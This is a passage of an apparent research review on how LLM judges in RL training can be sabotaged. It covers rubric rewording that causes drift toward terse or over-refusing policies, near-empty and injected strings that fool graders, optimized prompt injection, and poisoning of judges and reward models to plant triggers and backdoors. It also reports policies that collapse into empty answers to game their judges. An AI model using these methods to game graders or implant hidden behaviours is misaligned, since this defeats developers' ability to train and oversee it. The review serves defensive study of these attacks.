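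The altered rubric for RMB, which had the largest effect, also ranks a plain refusal above one that explains the problem or suggests a lawful alternative. The original rubric gave credit for steering the user toward something safer. If RMB's labels tend to favor refusals with some explanation, this change alone could account for much of the 27.9 points.

### From the judge to the policy

Ding and colleagues tested whether a judge's drift carries over to models trained on its labels. They had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 answer pairs per domain, once with the original rubric and once with the altered one. They then used DPO to train one policy on each set of labels, starting from Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters and Llama models with 8 billion. For harmlessness, they started from versions without the usual safety training so that existing refusal behavior would not obscure the result.

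Each policy then wrote four answers to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain, and a reward model picked the best of the four. DeepSeek-V3 compared the two policies' best answers. The table shows the share of comparisons won by the Llama policy trained with the altered rubric. If altering the rubric made no difference, the share would be about 50%.

| Training data | Test prompts | Helpfulness (real-world questions as target) | Harmlessness (PKU-SafeRLHF as target) |
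|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark only | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| Target only | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The policy trained with the altered rubric lost every comparison by more than sampling error would explain. DeepSeek-V3 judged the comparisons and had also rewritten the rubrics, so it was not fully independent. But two separate reward models gave similar results on the target prompts, with the altered-rubric policy winning about 40% of comparisons. Their scores also showed that training with the original rubric improved the starting model, while training with the altered one often left it no better or made it worse.

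The drift was also visible in the policies' answers. In one published case, a user asks a technical question and wants a short reply, but the policy answers with a single token where a brief explanation would have helped. In another, the policy refuses harmless requests. In both cases, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the other policy's answers.

The first row of the table is the most surprising. Those policies were trained only on benchmark data, on which the altered rubric had scored slightly better than the original, and they still got worse. Two rubrics can be about equally accurate and still produce different labels. On hh-rlhf, the benchmark for the harmlessness policies, the judge was wrong on 32.6% of pairs with the original rubric and on 30.9% with the altered one. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the labels differ whenever exactly one version is wrong. If the mistakes overlapped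 as much as possible, the labels would differ on just 1.7% of pairs. If the mistakes never overlapped, they would differ on 63.5%. Benchmark scores don't measure this overlap, but a developer can easily check it without new labels by counting the pairs on which the two rubrics lead to different verdicts and reading some of them.

### Example judgments, voting and a second benchmark

Ding and colleagues tried three common defenses. They added two or four examples of correct judgments to the judge's prompt, none of them from the target data. They combined the votes of Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and DeepSeek-V3. They also required the altered rubric to stay accurate on a second benchmark. The table shows how many points of target accuracy Qwen3-14B or the panel of three still lost, compared with Qwen3-14B using the original rubric.

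| Target | No defense | Example judgments (better of two and four) | Three-judge vote | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world questions | 9.5 | 9.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 4.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| RMB | 27.9 | 25.3 | 25.7 | 27.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Example judgments barely helped Qwen3-14B and could reduce accuracy. Two examples lowered Gemma's accuracy on the real-world questions from 0.583 to 0.512, although four examples raised its accuracy on RMB from 0.605 to 0.678.

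Voting recovered between 0.1 and 3.7 points. All three judges read the same altered rubric, so they tended to make the same mistakes. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of voting, because a panel using the original rubric might well have beaten Qwen3-14B alone. Giving each judge a rubric by a different author would be a better defense in principle, but this experiment did not test that.

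Adding the second benchmark roughly halved the loss on two of the targets but did not reduce it on RMB, where the same rubric passed both checks and its accuracy on the added benchmark rose from 0.869 to 0.892. The figures for those two targets are probably optimistic, because Ding and colleagues only picked again from the rubrics they already had. An editor who knew about the second benchmark could have optimized new rubrics against both.

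The obvious remedy is to label some pairs from the target itself. With 50 labeled pairs from RMB, a developer would expect the judge to agree with about 41 labels under the original rubric and 27 under the altered one, a gap that is hard to miss. The threat model rules this out by assuming that the developer cannot check the target, while the editor has 2,000 labeled pairs from it. That assumption could hold for a vendor with doctors on staff and a buyer without any, but it is a poor fit for a lone contractor or an intruder who has to work quickly.

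### From drift to a planted habit

The experiment shows that editing the rubric can damage a judge while still passing a benchmark check, and that the damage carries over to a policy trained with that judge. Planting a specific habit is a different goal. The search was designed only to lower agreement with the labels, and nobody chose the terseness or over-refusal that resulted. A harmless habit, such as naming one brand of painkiller in an otherwise good answer, might not count as drift, since the judge could still pick the better answer in nearly every pair.

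Ding and colleagues did not show that an editor can aim a rewording at a chosen feature. But their editor had to push the judge away from the labels on the target while keeping its benchmark results steady. That looks harder than adding a mild preference that rarely conflicts with the labels or the benchmark, so a competent editor with the same tools could very likely add such a preference.

The training method also limits what can be concluded from these experiments. In DPO, an edit to the rubric has an effect only if it changes which answer wins in at least one of a fixed set of pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers, and GRPO can magnify a slight preference among them, which could make an altered rubric more powerful. On the other hand, the rubrics in these experiments were general instructions for comparing any two answers, while the checklists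 in *Rubrics as Rewards* are specific to each question and leave less room for a general preference about style. If the buyer writes the judge prompt, a vendor would also be unable to change much of the text that the editor rewrote here. The policies were small, and it is an open question whether the results carry over to frontier models trained online.

Ding and colleagues also tried several other ways of revising a rubric, and most of them lowered target accuracy too. They say they chose the final rubric for every method by the same rule, taking the one with the lowest target accuracy among candidates that passed the benchmark. They present one rubric from a random search as evidence that drift can arise without adversarial intent, but an editor without such intent would not choose a rubric this way. The random search does show that an attack can take little effort, since choosing the worst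 of up to 30 ordinary rewordings lowered Qwen3-14B's target accuracy by 2.1 to 4.7 points.

One version of the search used only benchmark data until the final choice, so it comes closest to an editor who means no harm. With the rubrics it produced, Qwen3-14B lost 1.5 points on real-world questions, 0.9 on creative writing and 4.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and gained 2.4 on RMB. An editor who only wanted a better benchmark score would probably do less harm than this search did.

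### Edits made in good faith

No other group seems to have repeated the experiment. *When Rubrics Backfire*, listed by the machine learning conference ICLR, reports the same effect with the same largest drop and appears to be another version of the same work. Related studies have tested the underlying claim that a rubric's wording strongly influences a judge.

Rewording a prompt normally has some effect on a judge's verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges on reworded prompts and on exact repeats of the same prompt, and rewording reduced agreement in almost every case. A developer therefore can't treat every change in verdicts as a sign of sabotage. The direction of the changes is more informative. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes checking that a rewrite with the same meaning rarely changes a judge's verdicts, and that a more lenient version changes them mostly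 from unsafe to safe, in proportion to the change in the text. Drift of the kind Ding and colleagues produced should fail this test, because the verdicts shift consistently toward short answers or refusals even though the stated standard hasn't changed.

The strongest support comes from *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study in which judges graded security reports on 12 simulated cloud systems. The team had planted every flaw, so it knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every item on a checklist. With handwritten checklists, 96% to 98% of correct reports passed, compared with 2% to 8% with checklists written by a language model. The model-written checklists failed correct reports mostly because they required things that were not part of the task, such as advice on fixing the problem. Swapping the judge among three current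 Claude models changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

They then asked a model to review the rubrics for gaps and ambiguities, as many developers do. Repeated review of a handwritten rubric cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6%. Another rubric contained a check, learned from labeled examples, that failed any report omitting a real risk. The reviewing model deleted the check as "vague," and the share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. So a rubric can get much worse even when everyone involved has good intentions. These changes are easier to catch than an attacker's, though, because a modest set of labeled reports from the same task reveals them. A test set of mostly flawed reports may not. One of the model-written rubrics failed nearly every report and would still score 89% accuracy on a set that was 90%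 flawed.

However, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that reversing the meaning of the criteria usually failed to reverse the verdicts. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Judges seem to apply their own standard of a good answer and ignore criteria that plainly contradict it. If so, someone editing a rubric will have more success with a preference the judge already partly has. This may be why brevity and caution were easy to find.

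### Locked rubrics

A developer worried about edits to a rubric can forbid them. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that does this, though their concern was inconsistent scoring rather than attackers. A language model converts the rubric once into a fixed package of checklist items, score descriptions and rules for evidence. The system computes a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a character, and uses the same package for every answer. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites supporting passages, which a program checks where it can. Finally, the system adjusts the scores to match a set of human scores.

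Locking seems to make scores somewhat more reliable. Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scorers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Without the lock, agreement fell from 0.708 to 0.677 on student essays and from 0.398 to 0.341 on summaries, with similar drops on two other datasets. None of the four drops exceeds 1.5 standard errors, so the evidence for each is weak, but agreement fell on all four datasets. Scores from the full system also stayed fairly stable when the team paraphrased the original rubric or reversed the order of its criteria.

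A lock protects a rubric against later changes. If a vendor sends a hash with each approved rubric, the developer can detect any edit an intruder makes afterward. But a lock doesn't help if the rubric was already bad, and Hong and colleagues say their system can preserve the flaws of its source. The editor in the drift experiment would submit an improved version with a good benchmark score, and the developer would approve it and lock it. The conversion step adds another risk because a language model rewrites the rubric, so a careful developer would review the converted package as well as the original. The lock also covers only the text, so the scores can still change if the company hosting the judge updates the model.

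Locking a judge's evidence, rather than only its rubric, can make its verdicts worse. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, had a judge write down its evidence about two answers, froze that record, and then asked for a verdict based on the record alone. Agreement with human preferences was 4.3 points lower for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6 points lower for GPT-5 than when the judge wrote down evidence but could still see the answers. The verdicts also depended more on which answer came first. RULERS avoids this problem because its judge reads the text while applying the locked checklist.

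Most developers will want to revise their rubrics, so they need a way to decide which edits to accept. Asgari and colleagues treat a rubric edit like a change to software. They divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the checks that failed it. A check gets credit when it fails a flawed report and blame when it fails a correct one. Of 186 checks that the reviewing models had deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two carried any blame. The team's best rule for accepting edits combines these scores with a test on labeled examples and a ban on deleting checks that came from human labels. It kept nine of ten drifting rubrics within five points of their starting quality.

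Under this all-or-nothing scoring, a planted check for an irrelevant feature would fail many correct reports and quickly accumulate blame. In a rubric with points, an answer without the feature misses only a small bonus, so the method would need changes to detect the same kind of planted check.

*RubricWorld* (2026) requires each rubric edit to correct at least 80% of the errors it targets and make at most 8% of the correct verdicts wrong, with a margin for sampling error in both cases. These rates are measured on answers that were not used to write the edit. The edits behind Ding and colleagues' three largest drops would break the 8% limit, since each made at least 10% of the correct verdicts on the target data wrong. But a developer would see this only by testing on the target data, and *RubricWorld*'s guarantees cover only the kinds of decision listed before the test.

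## Experiments on text that misleads the judge

A model judge receives the rubric, the question, a reference answer, any task files and the policy's answer as one long text, and it has no reliable way to treat some of that text as instructions and the rest as material to assess. A note in a task file about how to grade can therefore work like a line of the rubric, and an answer can gain points by including a claim that it is correct.

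The effect of misleading text depends on who wrote it. A supplier can plant it in the question, the reference answer or the files, where the judge reads the same words for every answer in a group. GRPO only compares answers within a group, so planted text affects training only if it makes the judge favor some answers over others, rather than raising every score equally.

A policy can discover misleading text and learn to use it without any attacker. If the text appears in only one of the policy's answers and the judge accepts only that answer, training reinforces it. Most of the experiments concern text in the policy's answer.

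### Near-empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the problem when a training run failed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words).

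They then tested a range of judges with ten near-empty answers. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openings to an answer in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish. Each one replaced the whole answer on five sets of questions, three in mathematics and two in general reasoning. None of the ten contains a solution, so any yes from a judge is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one string on one dataset |
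|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B retrained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (the same, plus 20,000 openings labeled wrong) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's input worked much better in mathematics, where the rate for Qwen2.5-72B fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on one dataset. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the flaw to judges solving the question instead of assessing the answer, which would explain why removing the question helps. It helped less on one general reasoning dataset, where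 the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A judge with a medical rubric also usually needs to see the question.

Zhao and colleagues recommend retraining the judge to fix this. They took an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and added 20,000 first sentences from model-written solutions, all labeled as wrong answers. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, agreed with human graders about as well as before. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples, though. An earlier judge trained on only those examples, from the same starting model, was already down to 1.1%.

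All these judges checked an answer against a known solution. A near-empty answer might do worse against a checklist of seven criteria, since the judge would have to make several mistakes to give it a high score.

### Ordinary text that flips a verdict

A short list of strings chosen by hand may miss most of what fools a judge. Li, Wu and Liu (2025) searched for such strings automatically in *AdvJudge-Zero*. They had a model continue each question, collected likely continuations of one to seven tokens, and kept those that changed the judge's answer from no to yes. A policy could plausibly write these strings during training because they are likely continuations. On 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems.

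That figure overstates how strong each string is, because it counts a problem if any string in a large pool works. For Llama 3.3 70B on the MATH dataset, at least one of the 936 strings in the pool fooled the judge on 99.9% of problems. The best single string worked on 32.7%, and the top ten together worked on 61.5%, a little less than the 68.0% for the ten near-empty answers from the earlier study. So on this judge the search found many more strings, but not more effective ones. Some judges are seriously vulnerable to a single string. "Okay," in place of an answer fooled Qwen3-30B on 50% to 87% of problems, depending on the dataset.

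The strings were also much less effective when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong answer. The rate was then at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges, but 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a mathematics judge built on Llama 3.

The retrained judges did fairly well, but not because of the added openings. Master-RM had a false-positive rate of 9.6% on MATH with the new strings, compared with 10.8% for the earlier judge trained without the 20,000 extra examples. Training a judge to reject one kind of empty text evidently gives it little protection against other kinds.

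### What happened in training

Li and colleagues also trained policies without showing them any of the strings. The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the judge was Qwen3-30B, either as released or retrained to reject the discovered strings. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of the 8,000 the run produced, a fairly low bar.

On MATH, five of the ten runs with the ordinary judge collapsed, and on a set of grade-school problems, three of ten did. No run with the retrained judge collapsed on either dataset. In the worst run, the judge accepted 5,629 wrong answers. Across both datasets, 88% of the wrong answers that the ordinary judge accepted were empty. A developer could block those with one line of code, but the policies also produced other text that misled the judge, including imitations of the hidden formatting that separates speakers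 in a chat.

How often fixed strings fooled a judge poorly predicted whether a policy trained against that judge would collapse. The discovered strings fooled Omni-Judge on 99.4% of MATH problems, but a policy trained against it did not collapse, because the policy never wrote them. The strings fooled another specialized judge, General-Verifier, on less than 4% of problems in every dataset, but all five policies trained against it collapsed. When an answer broke off early, General-Verifier filled in the missing solution in its own reasoning and then approved the answer. The outcome depends on how often the policy already produces the misleading text as well as how often the judge accepts it, and later experiments measure both.

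The two teams also got very different results for General-Verifier with the same ten near-empty answers. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems, while Li and colleagues recorded almost no false positives. The teams probably prompted the judge or extracted its verdict differently. A developer should therefore test a judge in the exact setup that will produce the rewards.

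### Newer judges

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes a similar test, run in November 2026, with 14 strings on 471 mathematics problems. The strings included near-empty answers, bare claims of correctness and commands addressed to the grader. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B accepted one string on 1.5% of problems and another on 0.4%, and never accepted the other 12. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also released in 2026, accepted a single bracket on 84.7% of problems and almost none of the other strings.

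Some current judges have nearly lost this weakness, but a recently released judge may still have it. The whole test takes about 6,600 verdicts per judge, which is little compute compared with a training run. The results for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are too old to show how today's proprietary models would do, and Li and colleagues tested only open models.

Training against a vulnerable judge does not always make a policy collapse. Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a judge that accepts many of the misleading strings, and in three runs of 300 steps the policy never learned to exploit them. Before training, only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers resembled any of the 14 patterns. The policies that collapsed in the *AdvJudge-Zero* experiments were smaller and trained at a much higher learning rate, which may have made them more prone to giving empty answers.

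### Injected instructions

Prompt injection means putting instructions, or text tuned to act like instructions, into material that a model is only supposed to process. *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who submits a poor answer and wants the judge to prefer it to a good one. The attacker can't see the competing answers, so they use a language model to generate stand-ins. They then attach a sequence of about 20 tokens to the poor answer and run a search that adjusts the tokens until the judge picks that answer wherever it appears among the candidates.

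In the first version of the study, the poor answer won 88% to 93% of the time with two small open judges, Mistral-7B and OpenChat-3.5. A persuasive sentence written by hand succeeded only about 10% to 20% of the time. The test used 20 questions, and the attacker needed a judge's weights and had to search for a new sequence for every question. Al Masoud and colleagues report that sequences tuned on Llama 3 8B also worked 79% of the time on GPT-4, so the attacker doesn't necessarily need the target judge's weights.

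The same review reports that detectors of injected text missed 40% to 100% of cases. The figure comes from Shi and colleagues, who tried three detectors on their own attack. One gives the model a task with a known answer alongside the suspect text and checks whether the model still completes it. The other two measure perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts the text, one over the whole text and the other over short stretches.

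The attack was a hard test for the last two detectors because its search penalizes surprising text in order to get past detectors of that kind. In the first version, this penalty lowered the attack's success rate by only one percentage point. The review's summary table gives a different miss rate, at least 70%. The range of miss rates is good evidence that these three detectors fail against an attacker who prepares for them, but little evidence of how they handle cruder injections. In another study that Al Masoud and colleagues cover, a perplexity detector did moderately well against short phrases that raise scores.

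Defenses that compare several verdicts look more promising. In tests by Maloyan and Namiot, which the review summarizes, a committee of seven different models cut the success rate of injections to between 10% and 19%. Voting helped much less against the altered rubrics of Ding and colleagues. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading an answer a second time against a deliberately false reference. An answer that passes both times must have passed for some reason other than being correct. A developer could adapt this method by scoring an answer with the rubric for a different question. This would not expose a criterion planted in the original rubric, because replacing the rubric also removes the criterion.

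Commercial judges are only partly protected. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that conventional attacks failed on Alibaba's judging platform, but an optimized text followed by a long irrelevant passage succeeded. An answer can also mislead a judge without containing anything that looks like an attack. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average, and larger judges were not much safer. A policy could learn to write persuasively far more easily than it could find an optimized sequence of tokens, and the persuasive text would look like normal prose.

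### From a higher score to a chosen behavior

The training runs show that a fooled judge can ruin a policy. That might be enough for a saboteur, but it doesn't help someone who wants to plant a habit unnoticed, because a developer would almost certainly notice a policy that writes blank answers. The blank answers also arose by chance, not because anyone chose them.

To instill a chosen behavior, a vendor would need text that raises the scores of only the answers that show it. The vendor could in principle hide an instruction in a task file for the judge to prefer a certain feature, which would act as an extra criterion outside the rubric. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks through the judge's own prompt succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than attacks through submitted text, so this would be easier for a vendor who also writes that prompt.

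A reference answer may mislead a judge even without a hidden instruction. If it names one brand of painkiller, a judge that compares answers with it may reward those that name the same brand. A model that drafts a rubric from the reference answer, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, may make naming that brand a criterion.

None of these studies has misled a judge in order to train a chosen behavior into a model. Al Masoud and colleagues tabulate nine attack studies, and only two, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Ding and colleagues, examine how a misled judge's verdicts affect a policy trained on them. Neither tried to produce a behavior picked in advance. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) implanted a chosen behavior through reinforcement learning with about 200 poisoned samples, but it used verifiable rewards and did not mislead a judge.

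Qwen3.8-27B ignored every command to the grader in its test, so the hidden instruction is easy to overrate as a way to plant behaviors. The reference answer seems more likely to work, because comparing answers with it is part of the judge's job. A simple way to test this directly would be to change one harmless detail in the reference answers of a medical dataset, train a policy, and count how often the detail appears in the policy's answers to new questions.

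## Experiments that poison the judge model

A poisoned judge can work without misleading text in the rubric or task files, and its trigger can be a common word or a writing style. A small amount of poisoned training data is enough to produce such a judge, but researchers have had more trouble getting a policy to learn from one.

### How a judge acquires a trigger

Some developers prompt a general-purpose model to act as the judge, while others train a specialized one. A training example for a specialized judge typically contains a question, an answer, a rubric, a reference answer and the correct score. To plant a trigger, an attacker inserts it into some of the answers and changes their scores to the maximum. Because only the trigger explains the altered scores, the judge learns to reward it, while still learning from the other examples to score answers by quality. The two rules rarely conflict,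 because ordinary answers don't contain the trigger.

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge this way from Mistral-7B, using 100,000 examples with scores from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, based on Llama 3 8B, to include the trigger in every answer, then had it answer 80 test questions.

They compared attackers with different amounts of access. Someone who posts text on websites that a developer later collects can choose the text but not its score, so they can only put the trigger into answers that would score highly without it. A dishonest annotator can also set the score. An attacker with full access, such as anyone who supplies a finished judge, can also choose which examples to alter. The table shows the judge's average score before and after each attacker altered 10% of the data.

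| Attacker's access | Trigger is a rare word | Trigger is a writing style | Trigger is a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 → 2.33 | 1.55 → 1.24 | 1.39 → 1.34 |
| Text and scores | 1.35 → 2.96 | 2.38 → 4.62 | 1.38 → 1.70 |
| Full | 1.51 → 4.90 | 1.77 → 4.00 | 1.77 → 4.71 |

With full access, every trigger worked. The answers were poor, averaging about 1.6 or 1.7 when GPT-4o-mini scored them. The attacker who controlled only the text had little success. The rare word raised the average by a point but earned the top score for only one of the 80 answers, and the other two triggers slightly lowered the average.

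An attacker with full access needed to poison much less than 10% of the data. When 1% of the examples (about 1,000) contained the rare word, the average score rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81% of answers got the top score. One vendor could easily supply that many examples.

Some of the poisoned judges also scored clean answers abnormally. Before poisoning, the judge gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini on 42.5% of clean answers. After poisoning with the rare word, agreement was between 45% and 55%, so a developer would have noticed nothing wrong. But agreement fell to 25% in the full-access case with the sentence structure as the trigger, and to 24% when an annotator used the writing style. Those drops are too large to be chance, even on 80 answers. In these two cases, the triggers that blend in best with normal text also did the most damage to normal scoring.

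The same method works on other kinds of judge. Tong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data of a small model that screens prompts for toxic content. They report in their abstract that the model then labeled toxic prompts safe 89% of the time, but their results table gives 82.9%, and the model had already missed 45.0% before poisoning. The effect was clearer on a model that ranks documents for a search system. With 10% of its data poisoned, it ranked the document containing the trigger first for 96.9% of queries, compared with 0.7% otherwise.

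These experiments test corrupted evaluation. An attacker could use a poisoned judge to win a leaderboard, for example. The model that wrote the answers learned from its own training data to include the trigger, and it was never trained on the judge's scores.

Tong and colleagues put the rare word in the rubric instead of the answer, and the average score rose from 1.48 to 4.44. This result would also be less useful in training than it looks, because all answers in a GRPO group share a rubric. A trigger there could raise all their scores equally and teach the policy nothing.

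### Merging two judges

Tong and colleagues found a defense that takes little compute: model merging, which averages the weights of two models trained from the same starting model. They merged a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs, giving each equal weight. In the full-access case with the rare word, the average score fell from 4.90 to 1.62, and no answer got the top score. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.0% to 53.8%. Further training on clean data lowered the score only to 2.79, and adding five worked examples to the prompt only to 4.65.

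Their explanation is that averaging dilutes the backdoor. In earlier research they cite, inputs with a trigger formed a tight cluster in a poisoned model's internal representations, and this cluster dominated the output. As the poisoned model's share of the average fell, the cluster spread out and lost its influence. This explanation makes sense if the second model is clean, but here both judges were poisoned. The two judges may have encoded the trigger differently, so that averaging weakened both versions, though the experiment did not test this.

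Merging did not help with the mildest attack. When the attacker controlled only the text, the average score was 2.33 before merging and 2.38 after, while agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell from 55% to 35%. Someone planting a harmless-looking habit would probably want something closer to this slight preference. Merging also requires the judge's weights and a suitable second model, so a developer cannot merge a judge that runs on a vendor's servers.

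### From a poisoned scorer to a policy

The first experiments on poisoning the judge used the learned reward models that preceded rubrics. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack called BadGPT, in which a trigger in the prompt made a reward model give high scores to text with the wrong sentiment. A policy trained with that reward model learned the behavior.

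Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to create a single word that would make a chatbot comply with any harmful request. They took conversations from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers, added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts, and swapped the labels on those pairs.

Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 conversations, was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at picking out the harmful answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. With 4% poisoned, accuracy fell to about 30%, so the model preferred the harmful answer in most pairs. Accuracy without the trigger stayed the same even with 10% poisoned, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the attack.

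The policy was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters against the poisoned reward models, using PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO is based on. The backdoor generally appeared only when they poisoned at least 5% of the data, about ten times the share that broke the reward model. At 3%, it worked if they trained for two passes over the data instead of one, though less well than at 5%. It also worked at 3% if they poisoned only prompts about murder, but then it did not extend far beyond that topic.

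For the smaller model, the reward model's accuracy on triggered prompts was almost the same at 4% poisoning (30.4%) as at 5% (28.2%), yet only the 5% version produced a backdoored policy. The reward model was already badly corrupted at 4%, so something later in the process must have kept the policy from learning the backdoor.

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) pursued a milder goal and achieved it more easily. They wanted the model to give longer answers, which cost users more when a company charges by the token. Their method, RankPoison, starts with pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. It discards those where swapping the label would most disturb the reward model's judgment of safety, then picks the pairs with the biggest difference in length. They swapped labels in 5% of a large safety dataset and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with PPO.

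In one version, the trigger was the word "How" at the start of a question. The policy wrote a longer answer than an unpoisoned model to 70.15% of questions with the trigger and to 54.37% of those without it. Average length rose from 65 to 81 tokens with the trigger and from 62 to 71 without it, so answers grew longer even without the trigger, though by less. The share of harmful answers to questions without the trigger also rose, from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer running safety tests might well notice.

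Wang, Wu and colleagues also ran a side experiment without a trigger, which is closer to planting a habit. They swapped labels to favor exclamation marks, and the rate at which these appeared in the policy's responses rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Corrupting the scorer's training data was therefore enough to produce a habit they had chosen in advance. However, RankPoison assumes an attacker who can search the entire dataset for the best pairs to alter, which an ordinary annotator could not do.

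### Why the behavior was hard to pass on

A policy can learn a triggered behavior only from training prompts that contain the trigger. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would train the policy on the same prompts as the reward model, so the policy would also see their poisoned prompts. If the developer used new prompts, their trigger, "SUDO", would never appear and the reward model's flaw would have no effect. RankPoison avoided this problem because its trigger was "How", a common first word in questions.

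The policy must also produce the behavior at least occasionally, so a corrupted scorer has little to reward if the model nearly always refuses harmful requests. Longer answers are easier to reward, because some answers in any group will be longer than others. An attacker who poisons examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy given answers, can write the bad answers directly, so the model doesn't need to produce them first.

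Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, tried to estimate how often a model must already show a behavior for a poisoned reward model to reinforce it. They poisoned preference data so that a model would mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a positive or negative way, without any trigger. In each round of training, the model wrote 32 answers per prompt and learned from the one that the reward model scored highest. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases, including every case where more than 5.3% of the model's answers already mentioned the name in the desired way before these rounds began. They infer that poisoning only the reward model would probably work only above that rate.

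The 5.3% figure is a rough guide, not a true threshold. All the models had also seen poisoned examples in supervised training, so nobody tested a poisoned reward model with a clean policy. Success above 5.3% does not imply failure below it. If a behavior appears independently in 5.3% of answers, at least one example will appear in a group of 32 answers 82% of the time, and in a group of eight 35% of the time. At a rate of 1%, a group of eight would still contain an example about 8% of the time. GRPO training could build on these examples, though it would start slowly.

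Some of the difficulty remains with DPO, where the attacker can write the bad answers and the policy doesn't have to produce them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run, and the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with a Pythia model and 7% with a Qwen model. The paper compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each pair of answers, and concluded that a learned preference for the poisoned answer carries over only partly to what a model writes. DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, which a model can do while giving both a low probability.

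### What a vendor can get around

A vendor that supplies both the prompts and the grader doesn't face the first obstacle. Its tasks are the training prompts, so it can put a trigger in as many as it likes. It can also train the judge itself instead of relying on a few altered labels among many unaltered ones. Rando and Tramèr thought poisoning 5% of the data might be impractical for an attacker, but a vendor that supplies 5% of a lab's tasks could do this through its normal deliveries.

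Such a vendor still needs the policy to produce the behavior, but it can check beforehand how often open models produce it. It can also word its tasks to make the behavior more frequent. If the lab first uses the vendor's example solutions for supervised training, the vendor can demonstrate the behavior in them. Without this kind of help, a dangerous behavior that the policy almost never shows would remain difficult to plant.

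All this assumes that the lab uses the vendor's judge rather than its own. Even then, a vendor that writes the rubrics could reward the same behavior openly in their text with far less work, though someone would be more likely to read it there.

Someone who supplies only the judge, for example as a free download, doesn't control the prompts, so they would need a trigger that turns up in other people's data. It doesn't have to be a fixed word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger as the trigger to try to make a model comply with violent requests. They poisoned DPO training data with varied angry messages, and the backdoor also responded to angry messages not seen in training. They used no separate judge, but a judge could presumably learn to respond to tone in the same way.

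### Recent experiments on the missing step

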